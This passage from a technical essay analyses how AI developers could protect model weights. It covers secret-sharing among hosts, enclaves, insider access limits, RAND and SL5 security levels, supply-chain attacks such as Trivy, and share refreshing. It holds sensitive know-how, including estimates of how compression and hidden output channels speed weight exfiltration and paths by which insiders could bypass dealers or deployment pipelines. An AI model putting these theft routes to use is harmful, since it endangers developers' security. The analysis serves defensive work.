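A frontier developer that trains its model in the ordinary way ends up with whole copies of it. It could delete them once the hosts have their shares, or guard them so tightly that no one acting alone can take one. Deleting them would be simpler, but the developer's staff use whole copies for much of their work.

### What the owner needs whole weights for

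Some of this work could move onto shares, under MPC, and more of it could move into enclaves.

| Work | On shares | In an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Going back to an earlier release | Yes | Yes |
| Compression for serving | Simple rounding, probably | Yes |
| Evaluation | Yes, but slow and expensive | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Small adapters only | Yes, with limits on what researchers can run |
| Interpretability | Not yet | Only with code approved in advance |
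| Training and checkpoints | Not at frontier scale | In principle |

When a new release has problems, the owner can go back to an earlier one without anyone reconstructing the weights, because the hosts can keep the old shares on disk and reload them.

Compression usually means rounding the weights to fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. Under MPC, the hosts must exchange messages to round a secret number. A comparison in VeilTune takes 432 bytes of traffic per host. If each rounding takes about as much, rounding a trillion weights would take about 432 terabytes per host. At $0.02 per gigabyte, that costs about $8,600 per host, which is affordable once per release. Better compression methods also run the model on sample text to find which weights matter most, and that would cost more.

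Evaluation mostly means asking the model questions and grading the answers, so testers don't need to see the weights. Ma and colleagues measured 10.6 seconds for one pass through Llama 3.1 8B. If every token took that long, a test with 1,000 questions and 1,000-token answers would take 123 days on one pair of servers. More servers would shorten the test, but sending the random key material between sites would still cost about $3.2 million. In an enclave, the test would take only slightly longer than usual.

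For fine-tuning, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, suggests a narrow interface. Researchers would send the server a list of input numbers and get back the output of the last layer, or send gradients for the last layer and get back gradients for the input, without ever reading the weights. Such an interface has to be very restrictive. A function that returns a single weight is dangerous because a short loop can call it for every weight in the model. Letting researchers choose their own loss function is just as dangerous, since an engineer could write one that reveals the weights a little at a time.

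Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, is harder to restrict. Researchers look at activations, change some of them, and write new code after each result. RAND noted that popular software for this work gives its users full access to the weights. Under MPC, researchers would have to turn each experiment into a secure program, and seeing enough of a layer's inputs and outputs would let them work out its weights. An enclave that runs only approved code prevents this leak if the reviewers are careful, but researchers then have to wait for a review each time they write new code.

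RAND offered a third option for such work. Researchers could run any code they liked on computers with no network connection, in a room that no electronic device could enter or leave. The computers would hold the whole weights, but a researcher could take out only what they could remember or write down.

Training is the hardest work to move into MPC or enclaves. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a file with the current weights and the optimizer's running averages, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of computation. Checkpoints from late in the run are nearly as good as the finished model. By the earlier estimate, MPC would lengthen a 90-day run to 74 years. Enclaves slow the arithmetic much less, but thousands of chips exchange weights and gradients throughout the run, so the chips would have to encrypt every link between them as well as every checkpoint.

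### Splitting the model again for every release

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the owner has to deal new shares with each release, using new random numbers. In the earlier example, the weight 13 had the shares 4, 15 and 11 modulo 17. Suppose the next version changes the weight to 14 and the owner reuses 4 and 15. The third share becomes 14 − 4 − 15 = −5, or 12. The third host sees its share rise from 11 to 12 and learns, without colluding with anyone, that the weight rose by 1.

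Repeated dealing limits how much deletion can reduce the risk of theft. A company that releases six versions a year and works on the whole weights of each for six weeks has a whole copy for 36 weeks of the year, even if it deletes every copy as soon as it has dealt the shares. If keeping a whole copy all year would carry a 20% risk of theft, spread evenly across the weeks, deletion lowers the risk to about 14%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the company usually builds each version from the last one and so wants to keep a whole copy of it.

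The owner could instead keep no copy between releases and ask the hosts to return their shares when it wants to train further. An engineer who wanted the weights in the meantime would need several other companies to cooperate, and they could ask why. However, additive sharing requires every share, so the owner could lose its model if a single host refused. A lower threshold would reduce that risk but let a smaller group of hosts steal the model.

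### What deletion would leave behind

An owner can delete only the copies it knows about. Besides the file it split, there may be checkpoints, backups, copies on the training cluster and copies researchers made for an experiment. RAND described five security levels for AI companies, and at the second it still expected untracked copies on the internal network. At the third, the company keeps weights in a few centrally managed places and employees can't make extra copies. A company below the third level can't be confident that it has deleted every copy.

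Related models would survive too. A version with its weights rounded to 4 bits is a quarter of the size of the usual 16-bit version and performs nearly as well for many purposes. Variants fine-tuned for particular customers and the base model from before fine-tuning also contain almost everything the main model learned, and the owner has the best reason to keep the base model. An insider who stole any of these would have most of what makes the model valuable.

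Outsiders can't check that an owner has deleted every copy of its weights. The owner can show them logs or destroy disks in front of them, but neither would reveal a hidden copy elsewhere. This matters if hosts, customers or a government are relying on the deletion. It also matters to the owner's managers, who would be relying on their staff's account of where the copies were.

Encryption makes deletion easier. If the owner stores every copy in encrypted form, destroying the key makes all of them useless at once, including backups that nobody remembers. For its highest security level, RAND recommended that companies have no way to recover lost keys to the weights. Destroying the key works only if the weights never left the protected machines unencrypted and nobody copied the key. To convince an outsider of this, the owner would need attestations going back to the start of training.

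### Who can reach the weights today

Since owners are unlikely to give up their whole copies, the security of the weights depends a lot on who can reach those copies. In 2024, RAND advised having fewer copies and giving fewer people access. At level 3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, it proposed letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with a limit on the output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, would need to approve each new full copy.

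The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these numbers. Some thought that weights couldn't be secure unless the company limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this limit unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. For the dealer argument, the number of people who must approve a copy matters more than the number who have access, because if any of 20 people can make a copy alone, a thief needs to bribe only one of them.

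Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, is one of the more detailed public accounts of what a company actually did, whereas RAND described what companies should do. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected them eventually to be low enough that it would probably catch a thief before the weights were out.

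If two-person approval works without exceptions, nobody can take a copy alone, and the dealer argument's third premise is false. But Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so there were still ways around some of them. Colleagues who approve dozens of routine requests a week may also stop reading them.

The policy behind these measures also did not cover insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights, as the dispute over cloud staff showed. Anthropic promised in its announcement to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders. The account is therefore good evidence that a frontier developer can require two people for access to weights, but only weak evidence that no single person at Anthropic could have taken them in 2025.

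### Whether the weights are too big to steal

Limits on outgoing data rely on the model being large, since a thief who can send out only a little at a time might need years to get a frontier model out. But the thief can compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this would help.

They imagined a thief who has broken into a server that answers users' questions. The thief controls some of the user accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers to them. The theft takes T days, where

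T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction that remains after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

For a model about the size of GPT-4, they assumed 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the output. In the text-only case, each user receives ten pages, or 240,000 bits, a day. These numbers give the following times:

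| What each user receives | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text a day | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any day, a thief limited to text output succeeds 0.25% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. The type of output matters even more than compression, so a company can make theft much slower by sending only text from the machines that hold the weights and converting it to speech elsewhere.

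The 32-fold compression is optimistic for the thief. Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared list, then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. The compressed model is unusable at first, but a thief can repair it with further training. Before compression, Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. After the team cut it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about 14-fold, and retrained it on a billion tokens, it scored 54.9%. At 28-fold compression, it scored 48.4%.

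The larger Qwen2-7B did worse. At about 11-fold compression, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though the team retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many. Even at sevenfold, it lost nine points. But Llama 3 70B kept most of its weights' precision at 160-fold compression, which suggests that big models may compress better. The team didn't test whether that version could still answer questions, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't demonstrate an attack.

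RAND had already advised companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. The experiments support that advice and suggest a bigger margin. At level 4, RAND proposed limiting the data that leaves the protected machines each year to about 5% of the model's size. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to get out. With 14-fold compression it would take 17 months, and with 160-fold compression, 46 days.

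None of this applies to an insider who can carry a drive out of the building, a case Brown and colleagues deliberately exclude. A portable drive can hold 3.6 terabytes uncompressed. Limits on outgoing data also don't protect small secrets. An encryption key, or a seed left over from the split, is 32 bytes long and would pass through the strictest limit in less than a second. A key is useless alone, but it can decrypt a copy that somebody has already taken.

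Brown and colleagues also tested ways to hinder theft or trace it. Retraining a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A hidden watermark worked better. It stored 128 bits in the weights of one layer, enough to record when and where the company made that copy, and it was still readable after light fine-tuning. If the owner put one watermark in its own copies and another in the version it deals to the hosts, it could tell whose copy a thief had stolen, which the tracing schemes for leaked shares can't do. But the team didn't test the watermark against a thief who tries to remove it, and an insider who knew how the owner made the marks could probably remove or forge one.

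### How the SL5 draft would confine the weights

The most detailed public plan for confining whole copies comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers. SL5 is Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels, which means protection against the top operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later proposed a national effort to do so. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and published a first draft of its requirements in March 2026.

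That draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), puts all whole copies in "weight enclaves". These are isolated networks of computers, each in a single building, not the protected areas inside a chip that "enclave" usually refers to. All work that uses the weights directly, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability, takes place there. Each weight enclave is part of a larger network with no connection to the outside world.

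The computers in a weight enclave run only code that the company has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, so a researcher can't open a terminal and copy a file. Experiments with unreviewed code run elsewhere on the larger network, without direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must use encrypted drives.

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five levels by how close they can get to the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company also interviews people at the top two levels and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the top level are custodians of the weights. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a custodian.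 Even custodians can't be alone in the rooms with the machines.

The company can enforce the two-person rule with cryptography by giving each of two custodians a share of the key that decrypts the weights, so that neither can decrypt them alone. Secret sharing adds almost no overhead for a key, and the custodians can generate the key without a dealer. This protects the stored file. Once the machines decrypt the weights to use them, the weights' safety depends on the signed code and the chips.

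If a company did all this, no single employee could take a whole copy, and the dealer argument would lose its third premise. Thiergart and colleagues question whether a company can. A private company can't check backgrounds as thoroughly as a government can, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit or threaten both people in a pair, so they suggest that companies may need government help with vetting. They also ask how far to trust a company's own security chief to certify its buildings, which is a fair question because the security chief is an insider too.

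The other doubt is about hardware. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the isolation of the graphics chip's memory depends on an enclave in the ordinary processor beside it, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Chip makers also don't promise protection against someone with physical access to the machine. Signing the code doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an attacker who controls a computer could run small operations, each approved and harmless on its own, in an order that copies the weights out. The chip could refuse any sequence that the company hasn't approved, or the company could allow only a few large operations that it has checked as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either would work for training and interpretability, or whether suitable chips will be available in time.

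The draft is also a poor fit for a model that outside companies host. Its main purpose is to protect models that do research inside the company, and it bans connections to external networks. Shares that the owner dealt from a weight enclave would be at least as big as the model, so they would exceed the limit on outgoing data. Somebody would have to carry them out on encrypted drives, with two people's approval, at every release.

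### A dealer that runs inside an enclave

The owner could also keep its staff out of the dealing by having a program split the weights inside a hardware enclave. Nobody at the company would then see the weights or the shares during the split. It could work like this:

1. The owner and the hosts agree on a short program that splits weights and does nothing else. The program includes a list of the hosts' public keys.
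2. The owner starts the program in an enclave. The program generates a key pair, and the chip signs an attestation that identifies the program and its public key.
3. The machines that trained the model check the attestation. They encrypt the weights with the program's public key and send them.
4. The program decrypts the weights, draws random numbers and computes the shares.
5. It encrypts each share with one host's public key and releases the encrypted shares.
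6. It erases the weights, the random numbers and its own private key. The hosts check the attestation and confirm that their shares are consistent.

The list of public keys in step 1 is essential. If an operator could type the keys in later, an insider could pose as all the hosts and receive every share.

Besides hiding the weights, this design leaves no seeds behind, because the random numbers exist only inside the enclave. The owner also never learns the shares, so a host whose share turns up for sale can't claim that the owner's staff leaked it.

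One ordinary machine can also split the weights, because splitting takes only random numbers and subtraction. For a trillion weights at 8 bytes each, three shares total 24 terabytes, which the machine could write in about seven hours at one gigabyte per second.

The protection depends on who can change the program. If the training machines accept any program that carries the owner's signature, an insider who controls the signing key can sign a version that also writes out the weights. The attestation would correctly identify the altered program, but the hosts check it only after the program has written out the weights. So the training machines themselves have to reject the altered program. They could accept only one exact program, or require signatures from several people, some of them at the hosts or at an outside auditor. They should also reject old versions, since an insider could bring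 back one with a known flaw. The protection also depends on who can change the software on the training machines. If the owner's staff can change it freely, they can take the weights before step 3.

Backups raise a similar problem, because the owner will want to be able to restore the weights after a failure. If only a particular chip can decrypt the backup, the weights are lost when that chip breaks. If the owner's key-management system can decrypt it, whoever administers that system can get a whole copy, and the enclave adds little protection. RAND's rule against recovering keys would prevent this, but few companies would risk losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A better compromise is to split the backup key among five holders, for example, so that any three can restore the weights and at most two of them work for the owner. The owner's insiders then couldn't decrypt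 the backup without an outsider, and it could still be decrypted if two shares were lost.

### Why not put enclaves at the hosts instead

An owner that trusts enclaves enough to deal shares inside one could put whole copies in enclaves at the hosts without splitting the weights, which would avoid nearly all the overhead of MPC. This is a serious objection to combining enclaves with MPC, because the combination has to rely on both.

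One reply is that the owner controls its own building. It can put its dealing machine in a locked room, search everyone who enters and require them to go in pairs. These controls matter because chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks, and at a host the people with physical access work for another company. The reply is good if the worry is about the hosts, but much less convincing if the worry is about the owner's own insiders, since they run the building.

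A better reply is that the dealer would expose the weights much less than enclaves at the hosts would. The dealer runs for a few hours per release, on one machine, and its program is short enough for several people to read in full. Enclaves at the hosts would hold the weights all year on thousands of machines, running complicated software that processes whatever users send. An attacker could use a newly discovered flaw in the chips against every host still running the model, but couldn't use it to steal the weights from a dealer that had finished and erased its data.

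The objection still holds for many owners. If an owner has ordinary internal security, an insider can take a checkpoint or a research copy without accessing the dealing machine. The enclave dealer then protects the weights for seven hours of the year and leaves them no safer the rest of the time. Such an owner would do better to spend the money on confining its other copies, and to use enclaves at the hosts.

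Splitting the weights removes a larger share of the total risk as the owner's own security improves. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, where the owner's risk was 2%, a three-way split beat an enclave at one host by only half a percentage point. Suppose confinement cuts the owner's risk to 0.2%. The total is then 0.7% with the enclave, most of it from the host, and 0.2% with the split. Splitting therefore helps most when the owner has already dealt with its own insiders, provided that a single attack can't reach all three hosts.

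## Whether hosts are independent when one owner deploys to all of them

Suppose an owner has split its model among hosts at three different companies, all running the owner's software, and has destroyed every whole copy. A thief now needs all three shares, but could get them through one engineer who can install a new version of the software on every host, because that version could send out the shares.

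In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a 1% chance of a shared attack accounted for almost all of the remaining risk from the hosts. The value of the split therefore depends on which people and systems can reach more than one host.

### Following a deployment to three hosts

The owner's engineers write the program that computes on the shares. An automated deployment pipeline builds their code, installs it at each host, and starts it as a running service. A key-management system stores encryption keys, controls which machines or people may use them, and lets the hosts' machines decrypt their shares.

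| Step | Who or what reaches several hosts | What an attacker there could get |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The build servers, and the outside components they download | Control of the program at every host, and so the shares it reads |
| Signing | The signing key and its administrators | The ability to make an altered program look genuine |
| Cloud accounts | The owner's cloud administrators and its login system | The machines and disks that hold the shares |
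| Delivery of shares | The service that sends them out | Every share, unless the dealer encrypts each one for its host |
| Key release | The owner's key-management system | The keys to every stored share |
| Updates | The system that installs new versions | Control of the program at every host |
| Logs | A central store for records and crash reports | Pieces of shares, and sometimes passwords or keys |
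| Support access | Engineers on call | A login to each host's machines |

A signature shows which key signed a program, but not whether the program is harmless. If someone has altered the program on the build server, the signing system will usually sign the altered version.

Logs can expose shares, even though they look like the least dangerous row. When a program crashes, it often saves its memory to a file so that engineers can find the fault. At a host, that memory contains part of a share. If all the hosts send their crash files to one store at the owner, matching pieces of their shares could build up there. If the owner also supplies the multiplication triples, even a record of one host's messages may be enough to recover the shared values.

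Support access is hard to give up because additive sharing needs every host. When one fails, the whole service stops, and the on-call engineers will want to look at all three to find out why.

How many of these links exist depends on the contract. Amazon's Bedrock gives the model developer's administrators and support engineers no access to the machines. At the other extreme, an owner could rent bare machines in three companies' buildings and operate all of them itself.

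### An attack through a security scanner

In March 2026, attackers used Trivy, an open-source security tool from Aqua Security, to steal credentials from many organisations at once. Trivy scans software for known flaws. Many companies run it automatically in their pipelines, where it can often read passwords and keys.

The attackers took a privileged access token from Trivy's own build environment in late February, according to Aqua Security. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for one Trivy component to malicious code. Pipelines that requested the component by one of those labels got the attackers' program. The advisory published by GCVE, a vulnerability database, notes that users who had specified a safe copy by its hash were not affected. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes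 if anyone alters the file.)

The European Commission was one of the victims. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that the Commission had received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. CERT-EU concluded with high confidence that the attackers used it to get a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. They took data on websites that the Commission hosted for up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies. The key also gave them management rights over other Commission accounts, but investigators found no sign that the attackers had moved into those accounts.

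The campaign then spread to other software suppliers. Microsoft (2026) describes later waves through Checkmarx, another security company, and LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models. LiteLLM's pipeline had automatically installed the compromised Trivy, and the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for only 40 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK estimates that these versions affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK based these figures on exposure, so the number of actual thefts may be much lower.

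A smaller case followed in November, when hackers used credentials from Qubole, a cloud data company, to steal files and keys from over a dozen organisations (Arghire, 2026, *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack*).

These cases are good evidence that an attack on one supplier can reach many customers who have separate staff, passwords and security teams. Three hosts that automatically install whatever the owner sends would be exposed in the same way.

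They are weaker evidence about stealing a split model. The attackers took whatever credentials they found, and nobody has reported a thief collecting matching shares of one secret from several companies. The Commission's 71 clients shared a cloud account, so they were more like customers of one host than separate hosts. The Trivy attackers also came from outside, so the case doesn't show how likely an owner's own staff are to misuse a pipeline.

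A model's size would also make it harder to steal. The Commission's stolen data came to about 92 gigabytes when compressed, and unusual network traffic was among the first warning signs. One share of a model with a trillion weights is 8 terabytes, 87 times as much, and it can't be compressed because it consists of random numbers. A host that monitors its own network should have a good chance of noticing such a transfer, as long as the attacker can't also disable the monitoring.

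### Why one company can't create independent parties

Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*. Their example is an app that backs up users' secret keys by splitting each key among machines at different cloud companies. The app's developer has administrative control over all the machines, so anyone who steals the developer's credentials can collect the shares and recover every user's key. An organisation is "by definition, a single party", so it can't supply several independent parties by itself.

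The obvious solution is to let other organisations control some of the machines, but this takes work. When Mozilla collected Firefox usage statistics with Prio, it ran one server and the non-profit ISRG ran the other. ISRG had to test and debug software across organisations that had no common release process. Meta at first needed months to add each new advertiser to a system in which the two companies computed statistics jointly.

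Some companies that look after cryptocurrency avoid this work by splitting customers' keys among secure devices that the companies run themselves. Customers must trust that the company set the devices up honestly. The company can lock itself out of the devices afterwards, but then it can't fix bugs.

A frontier developer can probably manage the negotiations. It already signs very large contracts with a small number of hosts, so a few months of extra legal work would be a minor burden. Giving up control of updates would be harder, because developers often change the software that serves their models and sometimes need to fix a security flaw within hours.

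### A public record of the code

Dauterman and colleagues propose that the developer keep the ability to update the software, but in a way that outsiders can check. It works like this:

1. The developer publishes the application's source code. At each host, it installs a small general-purpose program, called the framework, inside an enclave.
2. The framework runs the application in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps the application from interfering with the framework.
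3. To update the application, the developer signs the new code and sends it to every host. The framework checks the signature, records the code's hash in a log, and announces the hash before running the code.
4. Users and auditors ask each enclave for its attestation and its log, and compare the answers.

The log is append-only, meaning nobody can change or remove old entries. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry would change the hashes of all the later ones.

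An auditor can check that every host is running the same code and that it matches the published source, and can see which versions ran before. If two hosts report one hash and the third reports another, the auditor has evidence to show others. This works as long as at least one host's enclave is sound, since that enclave will report the correct hash.

A flaw in one chip maker's enclaves could compromise every host that used them, so each host should ideally use enclaves from a different maker. Only a few companies make them, so in a system with many hosts, some hosts would have to share a maker.

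To measure the overhead, Dauterman and colleagues had a host compute its share of a digital signature. This took 10.2 milliseconds normally, 14.9 in the sandbox and 15.8 in the sandbox inside an enclave, a total increase of 55%. Most of the increase came from the sandbox, which an owner could avoid by restarting the enclave and reloading the share for every update. The test used an ordinary processor and one small calculation, so the result is a poor estimate of the overhead for a language model.

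The proposal doesn't protect against bugs or backdoors in the approved code. If every reviewer misses a flaw, all the hosts will run the flawed code and the log will still be accurate. A malicious developer could also hide a backdoor that is very hard to find, so Dauterman and colleagues suggest that developers of highly sensitive applications consider giving up the ability to send updates. Hiding a backdoor may be particularly easy in MPC, where the program would only have to reveal a few extra values.

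The log is also better suited to users' keys than to weights. A user who sees a suspicious update announced can stop sending new secrets. But a host already has its share, and a new version of the code could read it as soon as it started. By the time an auditor complained, the weights might already have been stolen. For weights, somebody with the power to reject new code has to check it before it can read the share.

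### Letting users open the accounts

Kaviani, Tan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Flock* that enclaves are not enough, because a developer with full control of the machines could use side channels to read the secrets inside. They would rather the developer didn't control the machines at all.

In Flock, each user's app opens accounts with several cloud companies in the user's name. The app fills in the forms, and the user only completes steps such as typing in a code from a text message. The app then installs a small program in each account and splits the user's secret (for a cryptocurrency wallet, the key that authorises payments) among these programs and the developer's server. The developer has one share of the secret and no access to the accounts that hold the others.

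Keeping machines running all the time for every user would be too expensive, so the cloud companies start the programs only when a user needs them. These programs can't normally accept incoming connections, so the developer runs a relay that passes encrypted messages between them. Only the length of each message is visible to the relay.

Kaviani and colleagues tested Flock on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and compared it with three ordinary servers that were always on. Flock took 5% longer on average. Recovering a secret took 0.34 seconds with Flock and 0.30 with the ordinary servers, and signing a message took 1.36 seconds and 1.05. Flock cost 2.27 times as much as the ordinary servers when they were fully busy, but only 23% more when they were half busy. Below about a fifth of full capacity, Flock was cheaper.

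The developer still has some links to all the accounts. It pays the bills, and Kaviani and colleagues think whoever pays for an account could probably get into it in some cases, for example by calling the cloud company's support line. Their workaround is to give each user a virtual payment card with a spending limit. The developer also stores the programs that users install and writes the app. Flock assumes the app can be trusted because outsiders can read its source code.

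Flock works only when each computation uses data that is public or belongs to a single user. It doesn't work for a model that answers questions, because the model combines the owner's secret weights with a user's private prompt. Putting the owner in the user's role wouldn't help, because the owner would again control all the accounts.

### Signal's protection against its own staff

*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SVR3, a system designed by the messaging app Signal that explicitly treats Signal's own employees as possible attackers. SVR3 lets users who lose their phones recover a secret key with a PIN. It splits the recovery information among three clouds, each with a different kind of enclave: Intel's at Microsoft, AMD's at Google, and Amazon's own.

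SVR3 is designed to withstand a malicious employee who can start and stop machines and change their software, a cloud company that can tamper with its hardware, and an outside hacker. Any of them would have to defeat all three enclaves at about the same time, before Signal notices the flaws and replaces the affected machines, and would still have to guess the PIN.

Each cloud also limits guesses by holding a separate secret for every user, which it deletes after u uses. If each guess needs t + 1 of the n clouds, an attacker gets at most nu/(t + 1) guesses, rounded down. In SVR3, n is 3 and t is 2, so a limit of ten uses allows ten guesses.

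The update rule is most relevant to model weights. An enclave shares data only with enclaves that run exactly the same code, so a new version starts with no secrets. Each copy of the Signal app contains a list of acceptable enclave versions. When users install an app that lists the new version, their phones move their secrets to the new enclaves. The update takes about 90 days to reach everyone, and Signal has to run both versions until then. If an employee installed altered code at all three clouds, the enclaves running it would contain no secrets.

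Storing or recovering a key took 365 milliseconds on average. The test system could serve ten million users and cost $2,110 a month, or about a quarter of a cent per user per year.

The enclaves come from different manufacturers, but Signal wrote the recovery program that runs in all three, so a bug in it could affect every cloud. The system also relies on Signal's app. An employee able to release an altered version could make it accept a malicious enclave or send out the user's key. Signal publishes the app's source code so others can look for such changes.

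At the time of the 2024 paper, Signal had deployed an initial version of SVR3 to millions of users and was rolling out the full system. Signal may have since abandoned the three-cloud design. In January 2025, it removed a "deprecated" SVR3 field from its server code. The June and July 2025 entries in *Releases* for Signal's software library mention SVR2 (an earlier version without the three-way split) and a newer system called SVR-B, but not SVR3. These changes don't prove that Signal dropped the design, but they make SVR3 better evidence that such a system can work than that a company will keep it running.

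### The owner is in the user's position

In Flock and SVR3, the secret starts on a user's device. The device chooses which programs to trust and sends each one its share, and the company that writes the software never needs the whole secret. With a language model, the company creates the secret by training the model. Its deployment software, rather than a user's device, then chooses the hosts, checks their attestations and sends the shares. An insider who controls that software can make it trust any program.

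Signal also has millions of users with separate secrets. An attacker who tricks one person into installing a fake app gets only that person's key. An AI company has one set of weights for each model, so an attacker has to fool its deployment software only once to get them.

Part of SVR3's update rule could still work for weights. If enclaves could not pass their shares to new code, an insider couldn't steal the shares by sending an update. But the new enclaves would start empty, and the owner would need a whole copy of the model to deal the shares again after every bug fix. A more practical rule would let the old enclave pass its share to the new one only when the host approves the new code. The host could then block an update, as the phone can in Signal's design.

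### Refreshing the shares

Approving new code can't protect shares that have already leaked into logs or backups. The remedy for those leaks, as for seeds left over from the split, is for the hosts to refresh their shares with random numbers that sum to zero.

The hosts can choose these numbers in pairs. Suppose hosts 1 and 2 agree on the number 1, hosts 1 and 3 on 2, and hosts 2 and 3 on 10. In each pair, the lower-numbered host adds the agreed value and the other subtracts it. Host 1 adds 1 + 2 = 3. Host 2 adds −1 + 10 = 9. Host 3 adds −2 − 10 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17.

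| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Total modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 4 | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Change | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| New share | 7 | 7 | 16 | 13 |

If the owner's logs contain the first two old shares, adding them to the third host's new share no longer gives the shared value, 13, because 4 + 15 + 16 is 1 modulo 17.

For a whole model, each pair of hosts can agree on a 32-byte seed and expand it into a list of numbers, so they send very little data. Each host still has to rewrite its file, which takes a little over two hours for an 8-terabyte share at one gigabyte per second.

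A refresh doesn't help if the logs contain all three old shares, since these still add up to 13. The hosts also have to keep their seeds private, because an insider who can read the seeds can apply the same changes to the old copies.

Refreshing makes it much harder to steal shares one at a time. Suppose each host has a 3% chance of a brief break-in during the year, at a random time, and each thief copies that day's share. Without refreshing, the chance of losing all three shares is again about 1 in 37,000. If the hosts refresh every month, the thefts have to fall in the same month, and the chance drops to about 1 in 5 million. But refreshing would not reduce a 1% chance that someone sends a malicious update to all the hosts, because the update can read the new shares. It also doesn't reduce the risk from a whole copy that the owner has kept.

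### Which remedy closes which path

The remaining remedies close different paths through the owner, and an owner would need several of them together.

| Remedy | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that only the host controls | The owner's key-management system decrypting stored shares | Altered software reads the share after the host decrypts it |
| Release approval at each host | The owner installing software without the host's consent | The host's reviewers miss a flaw |
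| Reproducible builds | A build server secretly changing the program | The source code or an outside component is malicious |
| Public logs | The owner secretly giving one host a different version | Every host gets the same bad version, or auditors notice too late |

Any dealer can encrypt each share with its host's public key, as the enclave dealer does. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it protects only against someone who takes the encrypted file, because the owner's program still has to read the share to run the model.

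Release approval therefore matters more. Each host's engineers would review a new version and sign it with a key the owner can't use, and the host's machines would run only versions with that signature. The owner may already require two of its staff to approve changes, but both work for the same company and may rely on the same login system. If three hosts must approve a release, an attacker has to get past three separate groups of people.

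The Trivy attack supports this approach. A pipeline that specified an exact copy by its hash kept running that copy when the attackers redirected the version labels. A host that approves exact hashes would be protected in the same way, provided that someone examined the new code before approving its hash. Approving everything the owner sends would only delay the attack.

Reproducible builds would let those engineers check the program they are given. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Each host could compile the program itself and compare its hash with that of the owner's version. If the hashes match, the build server hasn't added anything. But the hosts would need the source code, which an owner may not want to give to companies that compete with it. The owner could let an outside auditor do the check instead,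 but if all three hosts relied on the same auditor, that auditor would become another shared path. Also, if the hosts all compiled the program with the same malicious component, they would all get the same malicious result.

A public log can store just the hashes of code versions, so it needn't reveal the code. Here it mainly prevents the owner from showing auditors one version and sending a host another. To prevent a theft rather than just record it, the enclave should not load a share until the new version's hash has been in the log for a fixed time, perhaps two days.

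If any k of n shares recover the weights, at least n − k + 1 hosts must reject a malicious update to keep the attacker from getting k shares. With three-way additive sharing, one host rejecting the update is enough, although the protocol must also stop the other two from tricking it into revealing its share. Two hosts must reject the update when the threshold is two of three, and three must when it is three of five. An owner that lowers the threshold so that it doesn't lose the model if a host fails therefore relies on more hosts to check its updates.

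The approvals also slow down urgent repairs. If the new version of the program can't work with the old one, the service has to wait for the slowest host, and a known flaw stays open in the meantime. One compromise is to let the owner shut the service down without approval but require approval to start new code. The owner could then close off a serious flaw within minutes, but doing so would cause an outage.

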